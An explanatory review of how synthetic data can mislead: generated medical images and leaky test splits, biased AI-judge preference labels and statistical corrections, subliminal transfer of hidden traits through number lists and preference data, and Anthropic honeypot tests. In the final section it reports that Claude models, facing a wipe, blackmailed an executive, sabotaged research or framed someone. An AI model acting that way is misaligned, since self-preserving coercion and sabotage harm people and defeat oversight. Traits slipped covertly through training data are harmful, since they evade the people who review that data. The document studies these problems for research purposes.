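Synthetic data can raise a medical model's score without making the model any better with real patients. In a study by He and colleagues, language models predicted their own reports almost perfectly while getting worse at predicting real ones. Image models can show the same gap if developers train and test them on images from one generator. Scores can also mislead when the test images are real but have influenced the training data, or when developers judge synthetic images only by how closely they resemble real ones.

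### Scores on generated X-rays

In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted Stable Diffusion to chest X-rays using images from CheXpert. They generated about 84,000 X-rays, 6,000 for each of 14 labels, mostly from short prompts that named a disease. They trained seven classifiers with and without these images. The real training images came from CheXpert, MIMIC and the NIH's ChestX-ray14. The team set aside 15% of each collection, and 15% of the generated images, for testing. The table gives the average AUROC of the seven classifiers.

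| Test images | Trained on real images | Trained on real and generated | Trained on generated only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.808 | 0.836 | 0.826 |
| MIMIC | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.818 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.784 | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Generated X-rays | 0.795 | 0.884 | 0.867 |

Adding generated images to the training data raised the average score by 0.03 to 0.04 on the real collections and by 0.09 on generated X-rays. The score of one classifier, a version of CXR-CLIP, rose from 0.783 to 0.902 on generated X-rays but only from 0.813 to 0.821 on MIMIC.

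Rehman and colleagues write that scores on the generated and ChestX-ray14 test sets often exceed 0.85 to 0.90, and take this as a sign of "strong generalization". All seven classifiers trained on the mixture did pass 0.85 on generated X-rays, but only one of them did on ChestX-ray14. The generated test set is weak evidence about patients because the label on a generated X-ray is simply what the researchers asked for. If the generator always draws pneumonia as a white patch in the same corner of the lung, a classifier trained on its images will learn to look for that patch, and the test will count every such answer as correct. The review *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* (2024) lists it as an open research question whether an algorithm's performance on synthetic data matches its performance on real patients. (Developers of language models face the same question when they generate the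 scenarios for an alignment test.)

The smaller gains on real images are more believable, but they don't show how the classifiers would do at a new hospital, because all three real collections also supplied training images. The article doesn't say whether the generator was trained on any of the CheXpert test images. Such overlap couldn't explain the gains on MIMIC and ChestX-ray14, which weren't used to train the generator. More surprisingly, classifiers trained only on generated images beat those trained on real ones in all three collections. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez reviewed 160 studies and found that training on synthetic images alone generally gave worse results than training on real ones.

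Rehman and colleagues also report that the AUROC gap between racial groups fell from 0.062 to 0.010 as they raised the generated share of the training data from 0% to 100%. They say generally that they tested on real images, but they don't name the collection used for the fairness results. In one fairness comparison, the CXR-CLIP classifier's average score was about 0.90, close to its 0.902 on generated X-rays and above its best score on any real collection, 0.858. The fairness test might therefore have used generated images. But another classifier scored higher in that comparison than on any of the four test sets, so the test may instead have used different labels or images. If the test images were generated, the small gap between groups could just mean that the generator draws a disease in much the same way for everyone.

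### Copies on both sides of the split

Testing on real patients doesn't help if copies of those patients are in the training data. Strotzer, Wagner and colleagues (2024) made this mistake on purpose in *Limited capability of MRI radiomics to predict primary tumor histology*. They wanted to predict from an MRI scan whether a brain tumour had spread from the lung, breast, skin (melanoma), bowel or somewhere else. For each tumour they computed 2,528 radiomic features, which are numbers describing its shape, brightness and texture. They trained classifiers on patients from Germany and San Francisco and used patients from Stanford as the outside test.

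Lung cancer was much more common than some of the other origins, so they tried oversampling, which enlarges the smaller classes until all are the same size. Random oversampling duplicates existing tumours. A method called SMOTE makes new ones by blending two tumours of the same class. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the features of two real tumours and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, the synthetic tumour is

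$$x_{new} = x_i + u\,(x_j - x_i).$$

In the correct procedure, developers set the test tumours aside before oversampling the rest. Strotzer and colleagues also trained classifiers with these steps reversed.

| Oversampling | AUROC on held-back tumours | AUROC at Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Duplicates, made after the split | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| SMOTE, after the split | 0.63 | 0.62 |
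| Duplicates, made before the split | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| SMOTE, before the split | 0.93 | 0.61 |

Copying tumours before choosing the test set can greatly inflate a classifier's test results. Suppose a developer has ten bowel-cancer tumours, copies each until it has ten entries, and then picks 20 of the 100 entries at random as the test set. A tumour in the test set has nine other copies, and the chance that none of them is in the training set is less than one in a million. The classifier can therefore get nearly every test case right by memorising the answers. If the developer had first set aside two tumours for testing and copied only the other eight, both test tumours would have been new to the classifier. SMOTE leaks information in a slightly different way, because a synthetic test tumour lies on the line between two real ones with the same label, and at least one of those is usually in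 the training set.

In the study, oversampling turned 1,354 tumours into 2,845 entries before the data were split into training and test sets, so more than half of the entries were copies. The classifier trained this way recognised every bowel-cancer tumour in the test set but none at Stanford. The Stanford results exposed the error because nobody had copied those patients' tumours into the training data. They also showed that oversampling didn't help even when Strotzer and colleagues did it correctly, and that none of the classifiers was much use.

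A second leak seems to have remained even in the correct procedure. Strotzer and colleagues tuned their classifiers by cross-validation, which divides the training set into five parts and tests on each in turn. They scored this with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. When they duplicated tumours only after setting aside the test set, F1 was 0.84 in cross-validation but 0.25 on the held-back tumours. Without duplication, the figures were 0.26 and 0.20. The researchers probably duplicated tumours before dividing the training set into five, so copies of the same tumour again ended up in both the training and testing parts. The cross-validation score alone would therefore have greatly overstated performance, even though the test set was properly separated.

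An image generator can leak in the same way, and the leak is harder to spot because the generated images needn't be exact copies of any patient's images. Khosravi and colleagues found a larger gain on X-rays that the generator had trained on, which was probably a mild case of this leak.

### A test at the generator's own hospital

In *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, Haberl, Ning and colleagues (2025) kept their test patients out of the training data but identified a less obvious overlap. In bone scintigraphy, doctors inject a weakly radioactive tracer and photograph where it collects in the skeleton. The team trained a generator on scans of 9,170 patients at Vienna General Hospital to find out whether its images could help a small hospital build a classifier for signs of bone metastases, cancer that has spread to the bones. The small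 hospital's data came from 181 patients in Brescia, Italy, of whom only 11 showed such signs.

The classifier was tested by cross-validation in Brescia, and then on patients from four other hospitals. When trained without generated scans, it did little better than guessing, both in Brescia and at the other hospitals.

| Test patients | Scans | AUROC without generated scans |
|---|---|---|
| Brescia | 181 | 0.436 |
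| Florence, Italy | 200 | 0.487 |
| Lisbon, Portugal | 934 | 0.544 |
| West China Hospital | 3,128 | 0.626 |
| Vienna, from 2020 to 2023 | 3,210 | 0.618 |

With 50 generated scans for every real one, AUROC rose by an average of 0.33 across the five groups. But Haberl and colleagues advise interpreting the Vienna result more cautiously than the others. The generator was trained on scans from the same hospital, taken between 2010 and 2020, so its images may have carried information about Vienna's scanners and patients into the training data.

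The average of 0.33 includes Vienna, and the main article doesn't break it down by hospital, but a rough check using the baseline scores shows that the improvement at new hospitals was large whatever happened in Vienna. Even if the classifier had become perfect in Vienna, it would have gained only 0.38 there, so the other four groups must have gained at least about 0.32 on average. If it had also become perfect in Brescia, the average gain in Florence, Lisbon and West China would still have been more than 0.2.

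The simpler explanation for the size of the gain is that a classifier trained on only 11 positive cases has learned almost nothing, and the generated scans added information from 9,170 more patients. Haberl and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on the real Vienna scans, to discard generated scans that didn't show the requested condition. Its scores at the other hospitals would show how much information was lost by passing the Vienna data through a generator, but they don't report those scores in the main article.

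The overlap matters more for their other results. They repeated the experiment with cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which protein builds up in the heart, and AUROC rose by 0.05 on average. Lisbon and West China had no cases, which left Brescia, Florence and Vienna. The baseline score was 0.968 in Florence and 0.978 in Vienna, and the maximum is 1, so most of the average gain must have come from Brescia, the hospital that supplied the real training data. Florence, the only remaining outside hospital unconnected to the generator, can't have gained more than 0.032.

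Haberl and colleagues also compared the classifier's predictions with patients' outcomes. Patients in whom the classifier trained on real and generated scans found signs of bone metastases were 3.8 times as likely to die over the follow-up period as other patients, or 3.1 times after adjustment for age, sex and other factors. This is the study's most clinically meaningful evidence, but all the patients in the analysis came from Vienna, the group whose results Haberl and colleagues tell readers to treat with caution.

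### Realistic images and useful images

Four physicians who tried to distinguish real scans from ones generated by Haberl and colleagues were right about 48% of the time, no better than chance. Researchers often offer such results as evidence of quality. Of the 160 studies that Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez reviewed, 50 included judgments by human readers and 101 reported an automated measure of image quality.

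The formula for the Fréchet inception distance, which He and colleagues used to track the decline of their X-rays, shows what such a measure can miss. For a single image feature with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the distance is

$$(\mu_{real}-\mu_{gen})^2 + (\sigma_{real}-\sigma_{gen})^2.$$

The full version does this for many features at once and also compares how they vary together. The formula doesn't include diagnoses, so if a developer swapped the labels "pneumonia" and "healthy" on every generated X-ray, the distance would stay the same, but a classifier trained on the images would learn the two diagnoses backwards. Leaving out a rare group of patients that makes up 0.5% of the images also barely changes the distance, because the mean and the spread stay almost the same. Developers usually measure the distance to the source data, so a perfect score means that the generated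 images match Hospital A's, including any gaps in its data.

*Enhancing Privacy* (2025) reports that synthetic CT and MRI scans were close to the real ones on two widely used measures, one comparing brightness and the other structure. But closer analysis showed that the generators had trouble reproducing radiomic features, and the researchers concluded that the usual measures can't ensure that synthetic data is usable.

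García-Hidalgo and colleagues directly tested whether quality scores predict how much synthetic data helps. OC Academy's *Why Synthetic Radiomics Data Fails Clinical Validation* summarises their June 2026 article in *European Radiology*. The researchers used three generators to make synthetic radiomic features for 50 public datasets, scored the results on five quality measures, and compared the scores with the change in a classifier's performance. Across all the results, higher quality scores correlated moderately with a bigger improvement, but the correlation disappeared within the results of any single generator.

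The overall pattern doesn't show that better scores mean better results for a given generator. Assuming that a pattern between groups also holds within each group is called an ecological fallacy. In this invented example, three generators each produce data for three datasets.

| Generator | Quality score on each dataset | Change in AUROC on each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 50, 60 | −0.03, 0, −0.03 |
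| B | 60, 70, 80 | +0.01, −0.02, +0.01 |
| C | 80, 90, 100 | +0.01, +0.04, +0.01 |

The correlation between quality and improvement is 0.68 across all nine results but exactly zero within each generator. Generator C has higher scores and helps more, but it might help for an unrelated reason. A developer who already uses generator B therefore can't infer that it will help more when its score rises from 60 to 80.

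Choosing the generator with the best scores may not improve a classifier. García-Hidalgo and colleagues chose generators this way, and according to OC Academy, training with the chosen generators' images gave worse results than training on real data alone. This is compatible with the correlation in the table, because better scores can go with less harm even when no generator helps. If every change in the table were 0.05 lower, the correlation would still be 0.68, but even generator C would make all three classifiers worse.

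OC Academy overstates the finding by calling it proof that quality measures are an insufficient guide. The article's title refers to "simulated external validation", so the tests probably didn't involve patients from separate hospitals. A weak link between quality scores and benefit could also be hard to detect within one generator if its scores vary little between datasets. Still, anyone who wants to rely on quality scores now needs evidence that they predict a benefit.

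### What ScoreCard measures

Better checks are becoming more important because some researchers want to use generated images to evaluate medical devices as well as to train models. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026), a group led by Virginia Tech has developed a statistical tool to ensure that generated images are accurate enough for clinical trials. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have released a broader set of checks called ScoreCard. *Beyond Fidelity* (Kahaki, Webber and colleagues, 2026) describes how ScoreCard works and reports tests on three types of image. ScoreCard builds on a scheme with seven dimensions of quality, set out in *Scorecards for Synthetic Medical Data Evaluation and Reporting* (2024).

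ScoreCard compares a synthetic dataset with a reference set of real patients. Two of its dimensions, congruence and coverage, concern resemblance. Congruence is how closely the distribution of the synthetic images' features matches that of the real images. Coverage is how much of the real images' variety the synthetic ones span. To measure coverage, the software plots both sets on a two-dimensional map, outlines each, and divides the area the outlines share by the total area they enclose.

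The other dimensions go beyond resemblance. Completeness is the share of expected information, such as a patient's age, that the dataset includes, and consistency is whether that share is similar across groups of patients. Comprehension is a checklist for the documentation. ScoreCard leaves the seventh dimension, compliance with laws and policies, to whoever supplies the data. Constraint is about whether the images break known rules, such as limits on the shape of a cell. If there are $N$ images and $I(s_i,c_k)$ is 1 when image $s_i$ breaks rule $c_k$ and 0 when it doesn't, the violation rate is

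$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_k I(s_i,c_k),$$

the share of images that break at least one rule. ScoreCard doesn't combine the dimensions into a single grade, so a good result on one can't conceal a bad result on another.

Kahaki and colleagues scored two synthetic datasets for each type of image. In the table, congruence is cosine similarity, one of three measures they used. Higher values in both columns mean a closer match.

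| Image type | Synthetic dataset | Congruence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Generator with broad training only | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Tissue slides | Generator with further fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Mammograms | Generator trained on Vietnamese patients | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Mammograms | Generator trained on Swedish patients | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Head CT | Simulated scans without contrast dye | Near 0 | Low |
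| Head CT | Simulated scans with contrast dye | 0.03 | Low |

ScoreCard also detected problems in synthetic tissue slides that a measure of realism would have missed. The synthetic dataset lacked about 44% of the accompanying information, compared with 12% for the real patients. Between 1% and 5% of the synthetic images fell outside the range of the real ones on individual features such as average brightness.

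The mammogram result is the closest to the two-hospital problem, because the reference patients were American and neither generator was trained on their images. The images from the generator trained on Vietnamese data captured less of the variation among the American patients, and Kahaki and colleagues suggest that regional differences may be why. But the two generators also used different methods, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the patients from that of the software.

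The head CT scans came from a physics simulation rather than a trained generator. The simulation started from one detailed digital model of a head and varied the arteries. Its scans were much more alike than the 1,800 real ones, which came from several manufacturers' scanners. The near-zero score for simulated scans without dye is less informative, because all the reference patients had received dye and these scans were meant to look different.

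ScoreCard's results depend heavily on the reference images. The reference set for tissue slides had only 16 images, and the researchers made the synthetic slides from outlines of cells in those images. In this demonstration, breaking a rule meant falling outside the range of the reference images. If a generator correctly drew a rare type of cell that none of the 16 images contained, ScoreCard could count it as a violation. Synthetic data that filled a gap in the source could therefore score worse than data that copied the gap, unless the reference images came from the target.

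Completeness has a different limit, since it measures whether the records include a diagnosis but not whether that diagnosis is right. Kahaki and colleagues set no passing scores and say that their results don't establish that any of the datasets is suitable for a particular clinical use. They are still studying whether ScoreCard's measures predict how well a trained model performs, which the quality scores in García-Hidalgo and colleagues' study did not. That work will itself require labelled scans of real patients.

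## Preference labels written by AI judges

A preference label records a judgment about which of two answers is better. When a language model makes that judgment, as is now common, the label is synthetic data even if people wrote the answers. An AI judge can label far more pairs than people can, but if it makes the same mistake on every pair, the extra labels only reinforce that mistake in the trained model.

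### Why developers use AI judges

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and labellers often disagree. Song reports that agreement on complex reasoning and coding answers is often too low to give a reliable training signal. It is hard to know how serious this is in practice, because most of the major papers on learning from human feedback don't report how far their labellers agreed, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). An AI judge applies the same written instructions to every pair, and other researchers can run it again to check the labels.

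Models trained on AI labels have also done well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind the method, reports that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue at a much lower cost. The comparison it cites is from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how today's much stronger judges compare with people. Bai and colleagues' results on harmlessness also favor AI labels, subject to the caveat about the crowdworkers' changed instructions. All of these results are averages, which can hide errors on a rare kind of request.

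### How a bias in the labels reaches the model

Preference models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of answers A and B, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%. Training a preference model means finding the scores that best fit the labels.

Suppose people slightly prefer the shorter of two answers, so that the longer one scores 0.5 less. By the formula, the longer answer wins 38% of the time. Now suppose an AI judge scores answers the same way but adds 1 point to the longer one. The longer answer now scores 0.5 more and wins 62% of the time.

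With 100 labels from this judge, the standard error of the win rate is about 4.9 percentage points. With 10,000 labels it falls to about 0.5 points, but the estimate is still centred on 62%, while the true win rate is 38%.

Reinforcement learning can then turn a modest bias into a strong habit. In the standard version, training rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The best possible model under this rule gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with probability

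$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{ref}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model wrote the long and the short answer equally often and $\beta$ is 0.25, the judge's labels lead to a model that writes the long one 88% of the time. Labels from people would have led to 12%. Guidance in diffusion models exaggerates correlations in a similar way.

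Random mistakes do much less damage than consistent ones. If human labellers pressed the wrong button on 20% of pairs, the longer answer would win about 43% of the time instead of 38%, still less than half. Five hundred such labels would have a standard error of 2.2 points, enough to show fairly reliably that people prefer the shorter answer. The judge's 10,000 labels would show the opposite, so its consistency is an advantage only if its judgments are correct.

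*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists three known biases of AI judges: they tend to favour longer answers, answers from models similar to themselves, and whichever answer comes first. Song describes a remedy for each. Developers can adjust for length, use a judge from a different model family, or show every pair in both orders. But these remedies work only for biases that somebody has already identified.

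### Correcting AI labels with human ones

Xia and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require anyone to name the bias. The developer needs a large set of $N$ pairs with AI labels and a smaller set of $n$ pairs that have both an AI label $\hat z_i$ and a human label $z_i$. Write $\ell_i(z)$ for the model's training penalty on pair $i$ when the label is $z$. The corrected penalty is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI set}}\ell_i(\hat z_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human set}}w_i\left[\ell_i(\hat z_i)-\ell_i(z_i)\right].$$

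The first part is ordinary training on AI labels. The second part subtracts the change in the penalty that comes from replacing human labels with AI ones. The weight $w_i$ corrects for differences between the answers in the two sets, so a pair whose answers are ten times as likely in the AI set as in the human set counts ten times as much.

The same idea corrects the estimate in the length example. On the 10,000 AI-labelled pairs, the longer answer wins 62% of the time. On 500 pairs labelled by both the judge and people, it wins about 62% of the time according to the judge and 38% according to people. Subtracting the 24-point difference from 62% gives the right answer, 38%.

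AI labels add more when the judge agrees with people more often. In this example, the judge and the people must disagree on at least 24% of pairs. Even at that minimum, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.0 points, only slightly better than the 2.2 points from the 500 human labels alone. If they disagreed on only 4% of pairs, the standard error would be about 1.0 points. Xia and colleagues prove a similar result for the trained model. Their upper bound on how far it can fall short of the best model includes a term for the human labels that is proportional to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate of disagreement.

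To test the method, the researchers flipped 40% of the labels in a preference dataset at random to imitate a poor AI judge, then restored the original labels on a random 20% of the pairs. They trained three assistants with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate preference model. The first assistant learned from all the labels as if they were equally reliable, the second used the correction, and the third had the original label for every pair. In a further test, a small language model labelled the pairs and a larger one replaced the human labellers.

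The table shows how often each assistant's output won a comparison. For film reviews, a program compared the output with the starting model's by scoring how positive the text was. For the other tasks, a language model compared the output with a reference answer and picked the winner.

| Task and source of wrong labels | All labels treated alike | Corrected | All labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
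| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

With random flips, the correction recovered between 77% and 92% of what the wrong labels had cost. With a real AI judge it recovered 60%. (The figures for summaries and dialogue are for the lower of two temperature settings. At the higher one, the correction recovered only 53% of the loss from the AI judge.)

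The last row is the most relevant to practice because an AI judge's errors follow patterns, while random flips do little to change the direction of a preference. But no people took part in that test. The larger model supplied the "human" labels and also graded the results, so the test shows that the correction can bring an assistant closer to another model's preferences.

There is also no comparison with an assistant trained only on the restored labels. Those labels, one-fifth of the data, were all correct and may have been enough to train a good assistant. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the corrected AI labels added anything or the method mainly limited the damage they did.

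Xia and colleagues' second method directly estimates how often people would prefer the assistant's answers, without assuming the Bradley-Terry formula. In theory, an error in the judge affects this method less if the developer knows how the human-labelled answers were produced. In the tests with random flips, it recovered 29% to 46% of the loss at the same settings.

### When the human labels miss the same cases

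Both methods depend on overlap, meaning that the kinds of answer that matter must have a reasonable chance of appearing in the human-labelled data. Larger weights can make up for kinds of answer that are rare there, but not for kinds that are absent. The weights also adjust only for the answers, so if people label a different mix of prompts, the correction can be wrong even when the answers to each prompt are similar.

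Suppose 5% of the 10,000 pairs concern drug doses, and the judge chooses a confident but wrong answer in 80% of them, while experts would choose it in 20%. A random sample of 500 pairs for human labelling would include about 25 on drug doses, enough to reveal a difference of 60 percentage points. If the human labels came instead from an older collection of everyday conversations, there might be none on drug doses. The correction would then remove the judge's bias towards long answers but leave its errors about doses in the training data, and a test on everyday conversations would show only the improvement.

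Overlap is not enough if the people make the same mistake as the judge. Suppose the labellers are not experts and also choose the confident wrong answer 80% of the time. The AI and human labels would agree, so the measured bias would be zero and the correction would change nothing. Because the method treats human labels as the truth, it can bring an assistant only as close to good judgment as the labellers are.

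Xia and colleagues' main experiments don't test either situation. They took human labels for a random sample of the pairs the judge had labelled, which guarantees overlap, and they treated the human labels as correct.

### Where the labeller is unsure

A developer with few human labels might reasonably use them on pairs the AI judge is unsure about. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether that would catch the worst errors. In weak-to-strong alignment, a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. Researchers study it partly as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

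The weak model was a version of Meta's Llama with 3 billion parameters, and the strong one had 8 billion. For each of two sets of human preferences about safety, Osooli and colleagues trained the weak model on 5,000 human-labelled pairs, had it relabel another 5,000, and trained the strong model on those labels. They tested both models on a final 5,000 human-labelled pairs. They trained each model either by fine-tuning on the preferred answers or by reinforcement learning, which gave four combinations per set and eight in all.

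The researchers measured a model's confidence by how much more likely it was to write the answer people preferred than the other one. They counted scores above 0.5 as right and scores below 0.5 as wrong. They used the term "blind-spot deception" for cases where the strong model was confidently wrong (below 0.25) while the weak model was unsure (0.25 to 0.75), but this measure is evidence only of confident error, not of an intention to deceive.

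In six of the eight combinations, such cases made up less than 8% of the strong model's errors. They made up 16% and 46% in the other two, which both used reinforcement learning for the strong model. The strong models had similar error rates, so overall accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

Those error rates are also the main reason for caution. The strong models were wrong on 47% to 56% of the test pairs, about the same as guessing. The measure may partly explain this, since a model can recognise the better answer without being more likely to write it word for word. Whatever the cause, models that do no better than chance may not make the same kinds of errors as a useful assistant.

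Osooli and colleagues suggest using the variance of the strong model's confidence as a warning signal. Across the eight combinations, its rank correlation with the share of blind-spot errors was 0.93, and the correlation stayed high when they left out the most extreme case. This is less informative than it looks, because if a model is right about half the time, spreading out its confidence scores will almost automatically produce more confident errors. The supplementary tables are also inconsistent about how spread out the scores were in the most extreme case.

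A broader measure in the same study is more useful for deciding where to put human labels. It also counts confident errors by the strong model where the weak model was itself confidently wrong. In the combination that used reinforcement learning for both models, the result depended on the collection:

| Preference collection | Confident errors, weak model unsure or confidently wrong | Of these, weak model unsure |
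|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 48.6% of all errors | 45.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 30.0% of all errors | 7.3% |

Both columns are shares of all the strong model's errors. Checking the pairs where the weak model was unsure would have found nearly all these errors in the first collection but missed about three-quarters of them in the second. A developer who sends only those pairs to people would therefore be wise to add a random sample of the pairs where the weak model was confident.

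### Traits that pass through number sequences

A careful reader could notice the biases described so far, for example by seeing that the judge keeps choosing the longer answer. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

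In one experiment, researchers told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the lists. They trained a control student on numbers written by a model with no such instruction. For several animals, the first student named the teacher's favourite much more often than the control did. The effect was larger for politicians. One Qwen model named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control.

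The effect is real but unreliable. Some students became less likely to choose an animal after training on numbers from a teacher that favored it, and Ministral hardly changed. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they updated all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on with less computation. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt but in 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt, so a test using only the usual prompt would have missed the trait.

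*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trait can pass through preference labels alone. A neutral student model wrote all the lists of numbers, and the judge, another copy of the same Qwen model, only influenced which of those lists the student learned from.

For each prompt, the student wrote five lists. The researchers calculated how likely the judge was to write each list when told that it loved an animal such as cats, then subtracted how likely it was to write the same list under a neutral instruction. They labelled the list with the largest difference as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. They trained the student with DPO on up to 30,000 of these pairs, then asked it 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about its favourite animal.

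The experiment had two controls. One student learned from pairs chosen by a judge with no favourite animal. Another learned from the cat-loving judge's pairs with the labels reversed, which should reduce its preference for cats if the labels carry the judge's preference. The table shows the change in preference for the judge's favourite animal, apparently in percentage points.

| Judge's favourite | Labels as given, against neutral judge | Labels reversed, against neutral judge | Total difference | Total after second round |
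|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

For cats and lions, the labels moved the student model in the expected direction, and the reversed labels moved it in the opposite direction. The effect for pandas was close to zero.

In the second round, each trained student wrote new lists, and the judge's preferences again determined the labels. Magistrali and colleagues write in their abstract that the traits grow stronger over repeated rounds, but with DPO the total difference shrank for all three animals. It grew only when they fine-tuned students on the preferred lists alone (or, for the reversed version, the rejected lists), rising from 1.2 to 1.9 for cats, from 2.3 to 3.7 for lions and from 1.4 to 1.9 for pandas. Whether repetition amplifies a hidden preference therefore seems to depend on the training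 method.

The set-up also made transfer easier than it would be in ordinary use, where a judge reads two answers and states which is better, and nobody first subtracts a neutral judge's preference. When Magistrali and colleagues had the judge choose between two lists in words, the results were weaker and often went against the judge's bias. For all three animals, when the judge's bias came only from its instructions, the student trained on its labels favoured the target animal less on most questions than the student trained on reversed labels.

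Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested a more standard form of reinforcement learning, in which the reward is the judge's full score, without a neutral judge's score subtracted. They ran 48 versions of the experiment with different students, animals and kinds of text, and excluded two because the students' texts broke the rules. A trait clearly passed to the student in 17 of the other 46. The effects were small. The shift they use as an illustration changes the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. They also report that students' answers showed undesirable dispositions when the judge favored rude, harsh or persuasive replies.

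Kim and Choi's measurements are a reason to treat Magistrali and colleagues' figures as rough. Kim and Choi found that students also changed for reasons unrelated to the judge's animal, and that these changes were typically 1.4 to 8.5 times as large as the signal. They could separate the two because they ran many matched pairs of training runs for each version. Magistrali and colleagues' error ranges reflect only the choice of the 50 questions, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

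Kim and Choi's judges still scored each text by how likely they were to generate it, so judges that give verdicts in words have been tested less. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families. This gives developers another reason to choose a judge from a different family, besides avoiding a judge's bias toward answers like its own.

### What reading the data can miss

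Developers often check training data by reading a sample or filtering it with another model, but neither method helps much with number lists. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the panda-preferring teacher model's lists from the control lists, and it scored an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

Ordinary prose has the same problem. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a teacher model's preference for an animal passed to student models through faithful paraphrases of other texts. Preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins and by 18 when their content contradicted the preference. A reviewer who understood every sentence and approved the texts would still have missed their effect on the student.

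Other methods can still recover the trait from the data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for an instruction that would make a model most likely to produce the dataset. They first found a string of numbers that worked as an instruction, then asked the model to put it into words, and kept the sentences that best predicted the data. On animal number lists, 18 of 20 searches recovered an instruction that named the right animal. A language model asked to propose instructions after studying examples from the data named the animal in none of 20 attempts.

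Hu and colleagues also examined real preference data. They selected pairs from a public collection to favour a hidden trait, either flattering the user or wanting to harm people, although the selected pairs look unrelated to the trait. Training on these pairs strengthened the trait in all five models tested, including four unrelated to the model used for the selection. Using a judge from a different model family therefore does not fully protect against this effect.

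For almost all of those models, at least one of three searches produced an instruction that reflected the trait, while searches on randomly chosen pairs almost never did. But some searches missed the trait, including one for flattery that returned only a request to be playful and friendly. A suspicious result is therefore useful evidence, but the data may still carry a trait that a search didn't find.

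Developers can also examine the judge itself. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced each piece of data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. Testing the judge is easier than finding a trait in thousands of labels, because direct questions will usually reveal an obvious preference, such as a love of cats. Detecting a less obvious trait may require questions that nobody has thought to ask.

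## Constitution-generated training data at Anthropic

When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, almost all of the safety training consisted of chats, and the models behaved much worse in tests where they could use tools such as email. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to close this gap with data that Claude models generated, much of it from a constitution. Training on data that closely resembled the failed tests and training on data that looked very different both reduced misbehaviour on those tests to about 1%. The second kind of data required far less text, and models trained on it also did better on a broader assessment.

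### Good behaviour in chat, blackmail with tools

The tests were honeypot evaluations, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In the best-known one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive called off the wipe. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Another test gave models a chance to sabotage research, and a third gave them a chance to frame someone for a crime.

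Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the misbehaviour. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, bad habits might have spread from other training such as coding, or safety training might not have covered the situations where it occurred. They now think the lack of coverage was the main cause. When they ran a small version of the usual safety training on a smaller model, misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. This is consistent with safety training that improves behaviour but doesn't cover the situations in the tests.

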